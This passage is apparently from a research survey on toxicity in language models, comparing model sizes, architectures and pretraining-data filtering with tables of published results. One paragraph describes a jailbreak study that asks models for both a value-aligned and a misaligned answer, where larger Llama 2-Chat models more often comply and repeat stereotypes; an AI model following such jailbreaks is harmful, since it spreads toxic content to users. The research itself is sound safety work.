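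Memorisation could also be a direct cause. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a large public collection of text from which Jain and colleagues took some of their English prompts. A larger Pythia may have memorised some of the source documents and reproduced their toxic second halves. Testing the models on documents written after their training would rule this out.

Much of the toxic English text was pornographic. Llama Guard classified about 7,800 of the 25,000 English prompts as sexual content and only about 350 as violence or hate. The rise in Pythia's scores may therefore reflect explicit web pages more than insults or threats.

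Longer output is another possible cause. *GLM-130B* (2022), which introduced a model trained on English and Chinese, scored only the first complete sentence of each continuation because Perspective API's scores seemed to increase with sentence length. Jain and colleagues scored whole continuations, so part of the increase could come from length if the smallest Pythia models wrote shorter ones.

### How large the effect is

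Jain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.015 between parameter count and toxicity across all the base models they tested. A straight-line relationship with parameter count therefore accounts for about 0.02% of the variation in toxicity (the correlation squared). The correlation was still statistically significant (*p* < 0.001) because the sample was so large. A correlation of 0.015 reaches that level with about 48,000 observations, and each model supplied 50,000 English continuations.

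Comparing models from the same family gives a larger effect. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages, divided by the typical spread of the scores:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_1-\bar s_2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

The smallest Pythia model has an average score of 0.210 (standard deviation 0.19) and the largest has an average of 0.328 (standard deviation 0.28), so *d* is about 0.49. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random score from the largest model would exceed a random score from the smallest about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if size made no difference. Between the models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters, *d* is only about 0.02.

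The two statistics differ so much partly because the overall correlation combines model families trained on different data and in different languages, which can hide the effect of size. It also gives each extra billion parameters the same weight, although most of Pythia's increase in toxicity came below one billion.

Even within Pythia, size accounts for only about 2% of the variation in toxicity, judging by the published averages and standard deviations. The toxicity of the prompt accounts for about half, since its correlation with the toxicity of the continuation is 0.71. *GLaM* (2021) reports a similarly close relationship in a much larger Google model. A 56% higher average would still matter to a company generating millions of texts, but it would be hard to notice by comparing a few continuations.

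Toxicity may not level off in every model family as it does in Pythia. Jain and colleagues tested the base Llama 2 models in English, German, Spanish and French, and found that average toxicity rose from 0.271 at 7 billion parameters to 0.298 at 13 billion. The increase is small (*d* of about 0.13), but it occurs at sizes where Pythia's toxicity had already levelled off.

### Aligned models

Jain and colleagues tested two aligned families at three sizes each, and toxicity did not rise or fall steadily with size in either. The figures below are averages over English, German, Spanish, French and Italian.

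| Model | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 0.095 | 0.078 | 0.088 |
| Tulu 2, preference-tuned | 0.101 | 0.110 | 0.108 |

As model size increases, Llama 2-Chat's toxicity falls and then rises, while Tulu 2's rises and then falls slightly. All differences involving a 70-billion-parameter model are small (*d* below 0.15). Llama 2-Chat also produces so little toxic text that a trend would be hard to detect. Excluding Italian, its toxicity probability is 0.7% at 7 billion parameters, 0.5% at 13 billion and 0.7% at 70 billion, compared with 48% for the 7-billion-parameter base model.

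Jain and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the uneven results. Developers may not have adjusted the training settings separately for smaller models, or may have used reward models (which score answers during preference tuning) trained on larger models' output. Harmful behaviour may also be harder to train out of smaller models. These reasons would explain why a small aligned model is worse than a large one, but not why the smallest Tulu 2 had the lowest score in its family.

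A simpler explanation is that alignment weakens the link between toxic prompts and toxic continuations. For base models, prompt toxicity and continuation toxicity correlated at 0.65. For preference-tuned models, the correlation was 0.49 overall and only 0.16 on highly toxic prompts. If larger base models are more toxic mainly because they follow toxic prompts more closely, weakening that link should remove most of the effect of size.

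This protection is weaker against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass it. *FFT* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) put 526 provocative questions inside a jailbreak that asked for one answer aligned with human values and one that was not. Perspective API scored the second answer, and GPT-4 judged whether it would help to spread toxic opinions. *FFT* reports how non-toxic the answers were, so the table shows 1 minus each figure.

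| Model | Parameters | Toxicity score | Answers judged toxic in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 7 billion | 0.12 | 20% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 13 billion | 0.13 | 26% |
| Llama 2-Chat | 70 billion | 0.16 | 37% |
| Vicuna | 7 billion | 0.42 | 69% |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 0.34 | 63% |
| Llama 2, base | 7 billion | 0.29 | 88% |
| Llama 2, base | 13 billion | 0.28 | 57% |

Llama 2-Chat became more toxic with size, while Vicuna, a version of Llama fine-tuned on conversations, became less toxic. Cui and colleagues attribute this inconsistency to a conflict between being helpful and being harmless. Larger models follow instructions better, including instructions they should refuse. When asked whether male or female brains are more useful and intelligent, the largest Llama 2-Chat repeated stereotypes before warning against them, while the smallest objected to the question.

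The explanation fits Llama 2-Chat but not Vicuna, whose larger version should also follow the jailbreak better. The scoring method may have exaggerated the trend in Llama 2-Chat. When a model didn't give the two answers requested, Cui and colleagues scored whatever it wrote instead. A small model that failed to follow the format could therefore look safer than a large one that followed it.

*Bring Your Own Data! Self-Supervised Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Jain, Saifullah and colleagues, 2023) used a simpler test, which added swear words to the end of Wikipedia sentences and checked whether models replied with profanity. The share of profane replies showed no relation to size across base and instruction-tuned models from several families. The test misses insults that contain no swear words, and the models compared were trained on different data.

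### Recent model families

Since Jain and colleagues' tests in 2024, few researchers have measured toxicity scores across several sizes of a recent open base model. Newer work has mostly tested models of one size or measured harmful answers more generally. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, for example, the base versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B all had toxicity probabilities above 98% on toxic prompts. These models are almost the same size, and a much larger one could hardly score higher. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) reported low toxicity scores for most of the recent chatbots it covered, which leaves little room for larger models to score lower.

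Tests of offensive or harmful answers do include several sizes:

| Model family | Parameters, in billions | Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1 and 27 | Unsafe answers to new adversarial prompts | 6.2% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3 | 14 and 32 | Average harmfulness score | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3 | 8 and 70 | Offensive answers | 21.9% | 26.0% |
| Jais | 13 and 30 | Offensive answers | 42.5% | 53.4% |
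| AceGPT | 7 and 13 | Offensive answers | 57.5% | 54.8% |

The Gemma 3 figures come from *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), which uses new prompts generated from records of real incidents involving AI. On older, fixed tests, the two Gemma models differed by only 1.1 percentage points because both scored close to the maximum. The Qwen3 scores come from *ThinkSafe* (2026), where they are the starting point for a safety-training method.

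*A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) supplies the last three rows. Its test comes closer than the others to measuring toxicity, but it used only 73 prompts per model. The difference between the two Llama 3 models is three answers, and the margins of error overlap in all three families.

Other results favour larger models. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that larger reasoning models were generally safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that, among 46 open-weight models, larger ones tended to break fewer safety rules (rank correlation −0.357). Newer models also broke fewer rules, so release dates may explain part of that result.

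None of these tests can replace a measurement of toxicity. Deniz and colleagues found that models which did well on their new adversarial prompts tended to do well on seven older tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, but worse on two tests of harmful language in the output. A larger model could therefore refuse harmful requests more often and still write more abusive text, or the reverse.

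### Varying size and training data together

Researchers could settle the question by training a grid of models, with perhaps five sizes from 100 million to 30 billion parameters and four shares of toxic text in the training data. They would train every model on the same number of tokens and repeat some runs to measure how much results vary by chance. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) did part of this at one size, training 1-billion-parameter models on data with toxic shares from 0% to 25%. Their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, at 31.2% with no toxic data and 32.8% with a 20% share, so differences in general ability should not greatly distort comparisons between these models.

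The researchers would test each model without a prompt, then on harmless and toxic prompts taken from documents outside its training data. They should score the same length of text from every model and have people check a sample of the scores. For the prompted texts, they could fit

$$s=\alpha+\beta n+\gamma t+\delta\,tn+\eta c+\theta\,cn+\varepsilon$$

where *s* is the toxicity score of a continuation, *t* is the toxicity of the prompt, *c* is the toxic share of the training data and *n* is the logarithm of the number of parameters, set to zero for the smallest model. The terms *tn* and *cn* allow the effect of size to depend on the prompt and the training data.

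If size alone makes models more toxic, β should be positive, because it measures the effect of size on toxicity when the prompts are harmless and the training data are clean. If larger models only follow toxic prompts more closely, δ should be positive and β close to zero. A positive θ would mean that larger models reproduce more of the toxicity in their training data, as unwanted imitation predicts. If only the data matter, η should be positive and β, δ and θ close to zero. The Gopher and Pythia results suggest that any effect of size levels off, so the researchers should also fit the smaller and larger models separately.

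Giving a copy of every model the same alignment training would then show whether size still affects toxic output afterward. The Llama 2-Chat and Tulu 2 results can't show this, because their developers didn't vary the toxicity of the pretraining data and tested too few sizes to distinguish a trend from chance.

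## Do encoder-only, decoder-only and encoder-decoder models differ when fairly compared?

All Gopher and Pythia models are decoder-only, so they can't show whether architecture affects toxicity. Comparisons between architectures often use a small, older encoder and a large, recent decoder trained on different text. One controlled study found a modest advantage for encoders in classification, but it didn't test toxicity. In tests on toxic text, the decoders often did slightly better, but they were also several times larger.

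### Why attention in both directions should help

As a formula, the result of attention for token *i* in a text of *n* tokens is

$$h_i^{\text{encoder}}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_{ij}v_j,\qquad h_i^{\text{decoder}}=\sum_{j=1}^{i}a_{ij}v_j$$

where *v*<sub>j</sub> is the information from token *j* and the weights *a*<sub>ij</sub> add up to 1. The two sums differ only in where they stop. In a ten-token comment, an encoder can use 100 links between tokens (counting each token's link to itself), while a decoder can use 55.

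In the comment "You're so brave to show that face in public", "brave" sounds like a compliment until "that face" makes it an insult. An encoder's vector for "brave" can reflect the whole comment, but a decoder's reflects only the words up to that point, so it is the same as in "You're so brave to speak up". The decoder's last token still attends to both "brave" and "face", so a classification head on that token can detect the insult. However, the last token has to combine clues that an encoder can combine at every position.

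The encoder's expected advantage is therefore a matter of degree, and a larger decoder might make up for it. Including the comment twice in the prompt might too, because every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy. Decoders also get more training signal from the same amount of pretraining text, which could offset part of the encoder's advantage.

### Encoders and decoders with the same training

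*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) compared encoders and decoders using Ettin, a set of paired models from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same layers, pretraining text and training schedule. They differ only in the direction of attention and in whether they learned to fill in missing tokens or predict the next one.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on MNLI, a standard test in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tried many fine-tuning settings for each model and kept the best score, which makes it less likely that one design benefited from better settings.

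| Parameters | Encoder accuracy | Decoder accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 million | 79.5 | 77.6 | 1.9 |
| 32 million | 83.4 | 80.4 | 3.0 |
| 68 million | 87.0 | 83.9 | 3.1 |
| 150 million | 89.2 | 85.6 | 3.6 |
| 400 million | 91.3 | 88.2 | 3.1 |
| 1 billion | 91.8 | 89.9 | 1.9 |

The encoder scored higher at every size, and the 400-million-parameter encoder beat the 1-billion-parameter decoder by 1.4 points. That last comparison slightly favors the encoder, because Weller and colleagues could train the largest models on only a third as much text as the smaller ones. But the 150-million-parameter encoder also beat the 400-million-parameter decoder by a point, and both were trained on the full 2 trillion tokens.

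The table also shows roughly how much larger a decoder had to be to match an encoder. At the two smallest encoder sizes, a decoder about twice as large scored higher than the encoder. When the encoder had 150 million parameters, a decoder 2.7 times as large scored lower than it did, and one 6.7 times as large scored slightly higher.

Weller and colleagues then trained the models on the opposite task for another 50 billion tokens. A 400-million-parameter decoder retrained to fill gaps scored 87.6 on MNLI, down from 88.2. An encoder retrained to predict the next token fell from 91.3 to 89.4 but still scored higher than the original decoder. If the retrained encoder classified text using only leftward attention, as next-token prediction requires, then part of its advantage over the decoder came from its earlier training to fill gaps.

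Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had found that it was better to start with next-token prediction and then switch to gap-filling. Weller and colleagues attribute the disagreement to that team's smaller training set of 100 billion tokens, because a decoder's extra feedback would matter more with less data.

MNLI requires a model to relate two sentences, whereas a single slur can be enough to show that a comment is toxic. The encoder's advantage in toxicity detection might therefore be smaller on crude abuse and closer to the MNLI figure on veiled insults. The advantage does not extend to generating text. On ten tasks meant for generative models, the 400-million-parameter decoder averaged 53.1, compared with 50.7 for the 1-billion-parameter encoder.

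Weller and colleagues came closest to studying social harm when they had the models fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations. Encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns more often than decoders, though both favoured male ones. Since the models in each pair had the same training text, the difference suggests that the design and its training task can affect bias in a model's output.

### Toxicity detectors with different architectures

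Tests on toxic text have been less controlled. Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta (2025), in *From BERT to Qwen*, fine-tuned three models on a balanced collection of more than 100,000 hateful and harmless texts. The decoder-only Qwen1.5, with 500 million parameters, scored slightly higher than two encoders, DistilBERT (66 million) and a RoBERTa model (125 million).

Qwen was four to eight times as large as the encoders. It was also trained on the data three times instead of twice, in batches half the size, so its parameters received three times as many updates. If toxicity detection resembles MNLI, a decoder this much larger could match or slightly beat an encoder even if its architecture were worse for the task.

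Mon Gomis and colleagues balanced the two classes partly by duplicating texts from the rarer one, and their description places this step before the validation split. Copies of the same text may therefore be in both the training and validation data. This would reward memorisation, which probably favours the largest model.

In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how detectors perform on unfamiliar data. They fine-tuned four encoders and eight decoders on one hate-speech dataset at a time, then tested each on that dataset and on four others. The encoders were all "base" versions, the standard small size. The decoders were small (1 to 4 billion parameters), medium (7 to 12 billion) or large (24 and 27 billion). The table gives the AUC of three of the models, and its "Other" columns show the average over the four other datasets.

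| Training dataset | RoBERTa, same dataset | RoBERTa, other | Llama 3.2 1B, same dataset | Llama 3.2 1B, other | Gemma 3 27B, same dataset | Gemma 3 27B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.872 | 0.738 | 0.894 | 0.851 | 0.913 | 0.889 |
| HateXplain | 0.873 | 0.709 | 0.911 | 0.788 | 0.915 | 0.864 |
| Stormfront | 0.890 | 0.751 | 0.927 | 0.789 | 0.950 | 0.862 |

The small Llama led RoBERTa by 0.02 to 0.04 on familiar data and by 0.04 to 0.11 on other datasets. The difference was especially large on HateCheck, a set of constructed examples that includes negated insults and replies condemning hate speech. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, RoBERTa scored 0.664 on HateCheck and the small Llama scored 0.883. Girón and colleagues suggest that the encoders relied more on words that happen to signal hate in one particular dataset.

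Architecture is only one possible reason. Even the smallest Llama has about eight times as many parameters as RoBERTa and was trained on different, more recent text. Newer pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because ModernBERT, a much more recent encoder, outperformed RoBERTa on unfamiliar data for only one of the three training datasets. Large decoders don't always transfer well. After training on HateXplain, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral averaged 0.658 on the other datasets, below BERT's 0.688.

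The fourth encoder, DeBERTa, is hard to include in the comparison. Its AUC on HateXplain was 0.149, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it separated the two classes well but ranked them in reverse. Reversing its scores would give 0.851, close to the other encoders, so the cause may be a mistake in the labels or the scoring. Girón and colleagues also describe their fine-tuning inconsistently. They write that they used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, for every decoder, but also that they trained all the parameters of the small decoders.

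*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) covers all three architectures. When trained on all the available data, the models had nearly the same macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 for each label.

| Model | Architecture | Parameters | HateXplain | Latent Hate | Implicit Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large | Encoder-only | 0.4 billion | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| T5 | Encoder-decoder | 3 billion | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
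| Llama 3.1 | Decoder-only | 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Llama has about 20 times as many parameters as ModernBERT, and its largest lead was 3 points, on Implicit Hate, where a model sorts veiled hate into six types such as irony and stereotypes. The models also differ in their pretraining text and later training. Llama had already been through instruction and preference tuning, while this version of T5 had been trained on 1.8 million examples of written reasoning. In the earlier self-diagnosis test, T5 beat a much smaller GPT-2, but those two models also differed in architecture, size and data all at once.

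Nghiem and colleagues also trained T5 and Llama on only 256 examples of each label, with written explanations and a form of preference tuning. Llama scored 0.64, 0.69 and 0.60 on the three tasks, and T5 scored 0.62, 0.65 and 0.59. But when half of T5's examples used Llama's explanations, T5 scored 0.66, 0.66 and 0.61, beating Llama on two tasks. The source of the explanations mattered about as much as the choice between the two models.

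*Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (Nge, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that a decoder could do better or worse than the encoders, depending on the model and the measure. The study tested five transformers on three datasets and a merged version of them. On the merged data, OpenAI's decoder gpt-oss-20b was the most accurate at 87.9%, just ahead of the encoders RoBERTa and DeBERTa at 87.2%. That lead is smaller than the margin of error, which is almost a point for each accuracy because the merged test set had about 5,500 texts. Gemma-7B, also a decoder, reached only 83.0%, although it has more than 50 times as many parameters as RoBERTa.

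The encoders had much higher AUCs, with 0.918 for RoBERTa compared with 0.858 for gpt-oss-20b. This difference may come from how AUC was calculated. The AUC of gpt-oss-20b was close to its macro-F1 on the merged data and on two of the three separate datasets, which would be expected if Nge and colleagues had calculated AUC from yes-or-no verdicts instead of graded scores. They also used different default training settings for different models, so tuning could also have caused the gaps.

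HIPPO, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 decoder, is an attempt to replace specialised encoders. Its developers fine-tuned it simultaneously on 36 English datasets rewritten as questions and answers. *From Specialization to Generalization* reports that HIPPO averaged 70.3 on 17 tasks, compared with 68.5 for the best published system on each. Many of those systems are encoders, so the result seems to favour the decoder.

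But HIPPO also had far more training data. The same Qwen3 model averaged 68.0 when trained on one dataset at a time. On the 13 tasks where an encoder held the published record, these separately trained Qwen3 models beat that record on six and fell short on seven. An encoder trained on all 36 datasets would show how much of HIPPO's remaining advantage comes from its architecture.

A version of HIPPO with 0.6 billion parameters averaged only 29.4, mainly because it often failed to give a valid answer such as "yes" or "no", a mistake that a classification head can't make. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that small decoders can't recognise hate speech.

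None of these toxicity studies compares an encoder and a decoder with the same size and pretraining. GLiGuard, the small encoder that nearly matched much larger decoder-only guards, was also trained on different data from them. Weller and colleagues have released the Ettin models, so researchers could fine-tune each encoder and its paired decoder on the same labelled comments and measure the difference directly.

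### Toxic text from encoder-decoder and decoder-only models

Architecture could also affect how much toxic text a model generates. Jain and colleagues tested Aya-101, a multilingual encoder-decoder, and the decoder-only models Bloomz and GPT-3.5-Turbo. They grouped the 17 languages by how much text is available in each. In the table, AT is average toxicity and TP is toxicity probability over ten continuations.

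| Model | AT, high-resource languages | TP, high | AT, medium | TP, medium | AT, low | TP, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomz, 560 million | 0.142 | 0.272 | 0.157 | 0.239 | 0.163 | 0.311 |
| Bloomz, 7.1 billion | 0.182 | 0.342 | 0.169 | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.416 |
| Aya-101 | 0.179 | 0.340 | 0.203 | 0.350 | 0.212 | 0.394 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.197 | 0.264 | 0.207 | 0.287 | 0.216 | 0.271 |

The encoder-decoder model, Aya-101, doesn't stand out. It is about as toxic as the larger Bloomz in high-resource languages, more toxic in medium-resource ones and slightly less toxic in low-resource ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo has a higher average toxicity than Aya-101 in every group but a lower toxicity probability. This can happen if GPT-3.5-Turbo's ten continuations of a prompt resemble one another, which concentrates its toxic texts on fewer prompts. Preference tuning may have made its output more uniform.

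Even these modest differences are hard to interpret because the models' continuations differ in length. They averaged 96 characters for the smallest Bloomz, about 209 for Aya-101 and 524 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. If every 100 characters had an independent 2% chance of containing something offensive, whichever model wrote them, length alone would produce a fivefold difference, with the chance of an offensive passage rising from about 2% for the small Bloomz to 4% for Aya-101 and 10% for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

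Length can also bias scores in the opposite direction, because one rude phrase may raise the score of a long, polite text less than that of a short one. A simple formula can't correct the published averages for length. Evaluators would need to score equal lengths of text and report how often each model stops early.

Even then, the models' training would differ, because GPT-3.5-Turbo had preference tuning, while Aya-101 and Bloomz learned to follow instructions from different sets of examples. mT0 would be a better match for Bloomz because it is an encoder-decoder that the same researchers fine-tuned on the same multilingual instructions. This comparison would still be imperfect, since their base models learned from different text, but it would remove one of the main differences, the instruction data.

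### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Decoders also differ from one another in design. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. In Google's GLaM, every other layer has a set of experts, usually 64. A small gating network picks the two that best suit the token *x* and combines their outputs:

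$$y=g_1(x)\,E_1(x)+g_2(x)\,E_2(x)$$

Here *E*<sub>1</sub> and *E*<sub>2</sub> are the chosen experts and *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub> are their weights. The largest GLaM model has 1.2 trillion parameters but uses 96.6 billion, or 8%, for each token.

Whether larger models are more toxic is harder to answer for mixture-of-experts models, because "size" can mean either total parameters or parameters used per token. Google trained dense and mixture-of-experts models on the same text, so they can be compared at similar computation. One dense model has 1.7 billion parameters, and its 64-expert counterpart has 27 billion but uses only 1.9 billion per token. *GLaM* reports that mixture-of-experts models did better than dense ones on generative tasks for similar computation. On language-understanding tasks, they did about as well as dense models at small sizes and better at large ones.

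*GLaM* does not report such a difference in toxicity between dense and mixture-of-experts models. The improvement on other tasks does not imply more toxicity, or less. If toxic phrases are rare patterns that need spare capacity to learn, the 27-billion-parameter version should produce more of them than its dense counterpart. If computation per token matters more, the two should produce similar amounts.

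GLaM's evaluators also gave empty continuations a toxicity score of zero. That is reasonable for a chatbot that declines to answer, but it would make a model that often writes nothing look safer, even if the text it does write is just as toxic.

### Rewriting toxic sentences

Encoder-decoders have been the most popular models for text rewriting. When rewriting a toxic sentence, the model has the whole sentence from the start and should keep most of it. To turn "This stupid report is late again" into "This report is late again", it has to drop one word and copy the rest. Cross-attention suits this copying because it lets the decoder attend to the original sentence at every step.

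BART, an encoder-decoder model, suits detoxification particularly well because Facebook trained it to restore deliberately damaged text, which is a similar kind of repair. mBART extends the method to many languages. mT0, a multilingual relative of T5, has also been trained to follow instructions. Developers can fine-tune these models on pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, but such pairs are scarce. ParaDetox, the usual English collection, has about 12,000 training pairs, and many languages have only a few hundred.

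A decoder-only model can do the same job with the toxic sentence in its prompt, since each new token can attend to the whole prompt. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (Alimova, Monogov and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches in Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia, using 600 sentences from a 2025 competition and 701 new ones. The joint score multiplies non-toxicity, similarity to the original and fluency for each sentence, then averages the products.

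| System | Non-toxicity, competition set | Similarity, competition set | Joint score, competition set | Joint score, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewriting | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.825 | 0.854 |
| Tatoxa (based on mT0) | 0.982 | 0.859 | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.928 | 0.830 | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.804 | 0.895 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| mT0, English prompt | 0.778 | 0.879 | 0.580 | 0.537 |
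| Deleting listed words | 0.777 | 0.896 | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.904 | 0.770 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.900 | 0.734 | 0.539 | 0.642 |

Tatoxa, a fine-tuned version of mT0, beat the best large decoder-only model by 0.059 on the competition set and by 0.020 on the new one. The mT0 baseline scored higher than Claude and GPT-5 on the competition set but more than 0.1 lower on the new one, so whether encoder-decoder or decoder-only models rank higher depends on the test sentences as well as the models.

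The scoring also favors edits that change little of the text. Deleting words on a fixed list scored higher than both Claude and GPT-5 on the competition set, because it left the rest of each sentence untouched. Claude and GPT-5 removed toxicity more reliably but changed more of the text. That is not always a fault, because an insult without swear words may need a complete rewrite.

Tatoxa's success doesn't show that encoder-decoders are better at rewriting, because Alimova and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 31,000 pairs they had translated from Russian but gave the large decoders only an English prompt. They also trained three sets of added weights for Tatoxa and had each produce 60 rewrites of every sentence. They then used a toxicity classifier and a similarity measure to choose the best of the 180.

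Those are the same kinds of tool that scored the final results, so the selection process could favor rewrites that the tools misjudge. If a classifier wrongly passed 2% of toxic rewrites, and its errors were independent, it would pass at least one of 180 toxic candidates 97% of the time. Errors on rewrites of the same sentence are probably related, which would make the risk lower. A fair test would give the decoders 180 attempts and the same selection process, then have Tatar speakers judge the selected rewrites. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also released newer models since the ones in this test.

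The best English result came from a decoder, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek, in a published system that prompts it in several steps. *From Specialization to Generalization* lists that system's joint score on ParaDetox as 74.2. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 fine-tuned only on ParaDetox scored 65.2. HIPPO scored 64.8 with 4 billion parameters and 65.0 with 32 billion, so making it eight times larger hardly helped. GPT-5 mini, with a simple prompt, scored 35.3. DeepSeek and GPT-5 mini are both decoders that were not fine-tuned for the task, so much of the 39-point gap between them may come from the prompts.

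Neither study fine-tuned both an encoder-decoder and a decoder of similar size on the same sentence pairs. The English comparison has no encoder-decoder, and the Tatar one has no fine-tuned decoder. BART's training is a good reason to expect encoder-decoders to need fewer examples, but these results don't test that expectation.

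## Does removing toxic text before training make a model safer?

In several of the comparisons so far, training data affected toxic output more than size or architecture did. The obvious remedy is toxicity filtering, which removes documents judged toxic from the pretraining data. Developers do filter their data, though the steps they describe often concern sexual content. Cohere blocked websites known for sexual content, then used a classifier to discard low-quality text, including further sexual content, according to *Command A* (2025). The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated removal of "not safe for work" text. Critics of filtering argue that a model needs to see some toxic text to recognise it, and that later training can teach the model not to write it.

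### Lower toxicity scores and their cost

The case for filtering rests largely on a DeepMind experiment. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored the documents in C4 with Perspective API and trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the documents below each of three toxicity cut-offs. Every model trained for the same number of steps.

| Training data | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, no prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
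|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The strictest filter lowered toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by about 60%, but it also discarded 78% of the documents. Only 0.6% of C4 scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API, so nearly all the discarded text was rated as probably harmless. The model still wrote something toxic for 41% of the toxic prompts.

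Filtering the model's output worked better than filtering its training data. Welbl and colleagues took the model trained on all of C4 and had it generate up to four versions of each continuation, stopping when a BERT classifier gave one a very low toxicity score. Toxicity probability fell to 0.05 on non-toxic prompts and 0.31 on toxic ones, without retraining the language model. Combining this method with the strictest data filter lowered the probabilities further, to 0.01 and 0.08.

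Human raters agreed with Perspective API that the filtered models were less toxic on average. But among continuations that the API scored above 0.75, raters found far fewer toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger detoxification. After the strongest measures, most of these high scores were false positives. Among the most heavily filtered model's texts that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might therefore reduce mentions of gay people rather than reduce abuse.

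Filtering also made the models worse at predicting text. With the strictest filter, the loss rose to roughly that of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of the filtered model's size. On documents that scored below 0.1, the loss rose by 0.17 per token, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by a factor of about 1.2. On documents that scored 0.5 or more, it rose by 0.9, a factor of about 2.5. A developer may accept worse predictions of abusive text, but filtering also worsened predictions of harmless text, and did so unevenly.

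On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had almost the same loss for women (3.414) as for men (3.412), but filtering raised the loss more for women. Among the ethnic groups tested, the loss rose most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering also raised the loss more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English.

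These increases may understate the problem, because loss is a poor measure of what a model will write. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filters on the output. If every text has at least a probability ε of passing the filter, the loss per token on a document of *n* tokens rises by no more than

$$-\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

A filter that blocked 90% of texts about women would raise the loss on a 100-token text about a woman by at most 0.023, which hardly anyone would notice. The proof of this bound doesn't cover filters on the training data, but Welbl and colleagues think a similar concern applies to them.

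### A trade-off between writing toxic text and recognising it

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured a drawback of filtering that matters more to moderators. They pretrained decoder-only models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4 and the Pile filtered at several toxicity cut-offs. Their copy of C4 lacked the usual "bad" word filtering, so they could test that filter separately. They also tried an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents.

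To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on three labelled datasets and tested it on four test sets. The last column is the average of the four AUCs.

| Training data | Share kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Average AUC as a detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, least toxic text removed | 92% | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.901 |
| C4, unfiltered | 100% | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.889 |
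| C4, scores up to 0.9 | 95% | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.881 |
| C4, scores up to 0.7 | 86% | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.875 |
| C4, scores up to 0.5 | 76% | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.873 |
| C4, scores up to 0.3 | 61% | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.843 |
| C4, "bad" word filter | 79% | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.873 |
| The Pile, unfiltered | 100% | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.886 |
| The Pile, scores up to 0.5 | 81% | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.872 |
| The Pile, scores up to 0.3 | 60% | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.862 |

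Stricter filters generally made the models less toxic but worse at detecting toxicity, and the inverse filter did the opposite. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not close the gap in detection. At most cut-offs, though, the reduction in toxicity was large relative to the loss in detection. On C4, a cut-off of 0.5 reduced toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by 28% and lowered AUC by only 0.016. The loss became serious at the strictest cut-off, mainly on hard cases. On the last round of DynaHate, a collection of texts designed to fool detectors, AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.756, while on ToxiGen it fell only from 0.911 to 0.902.

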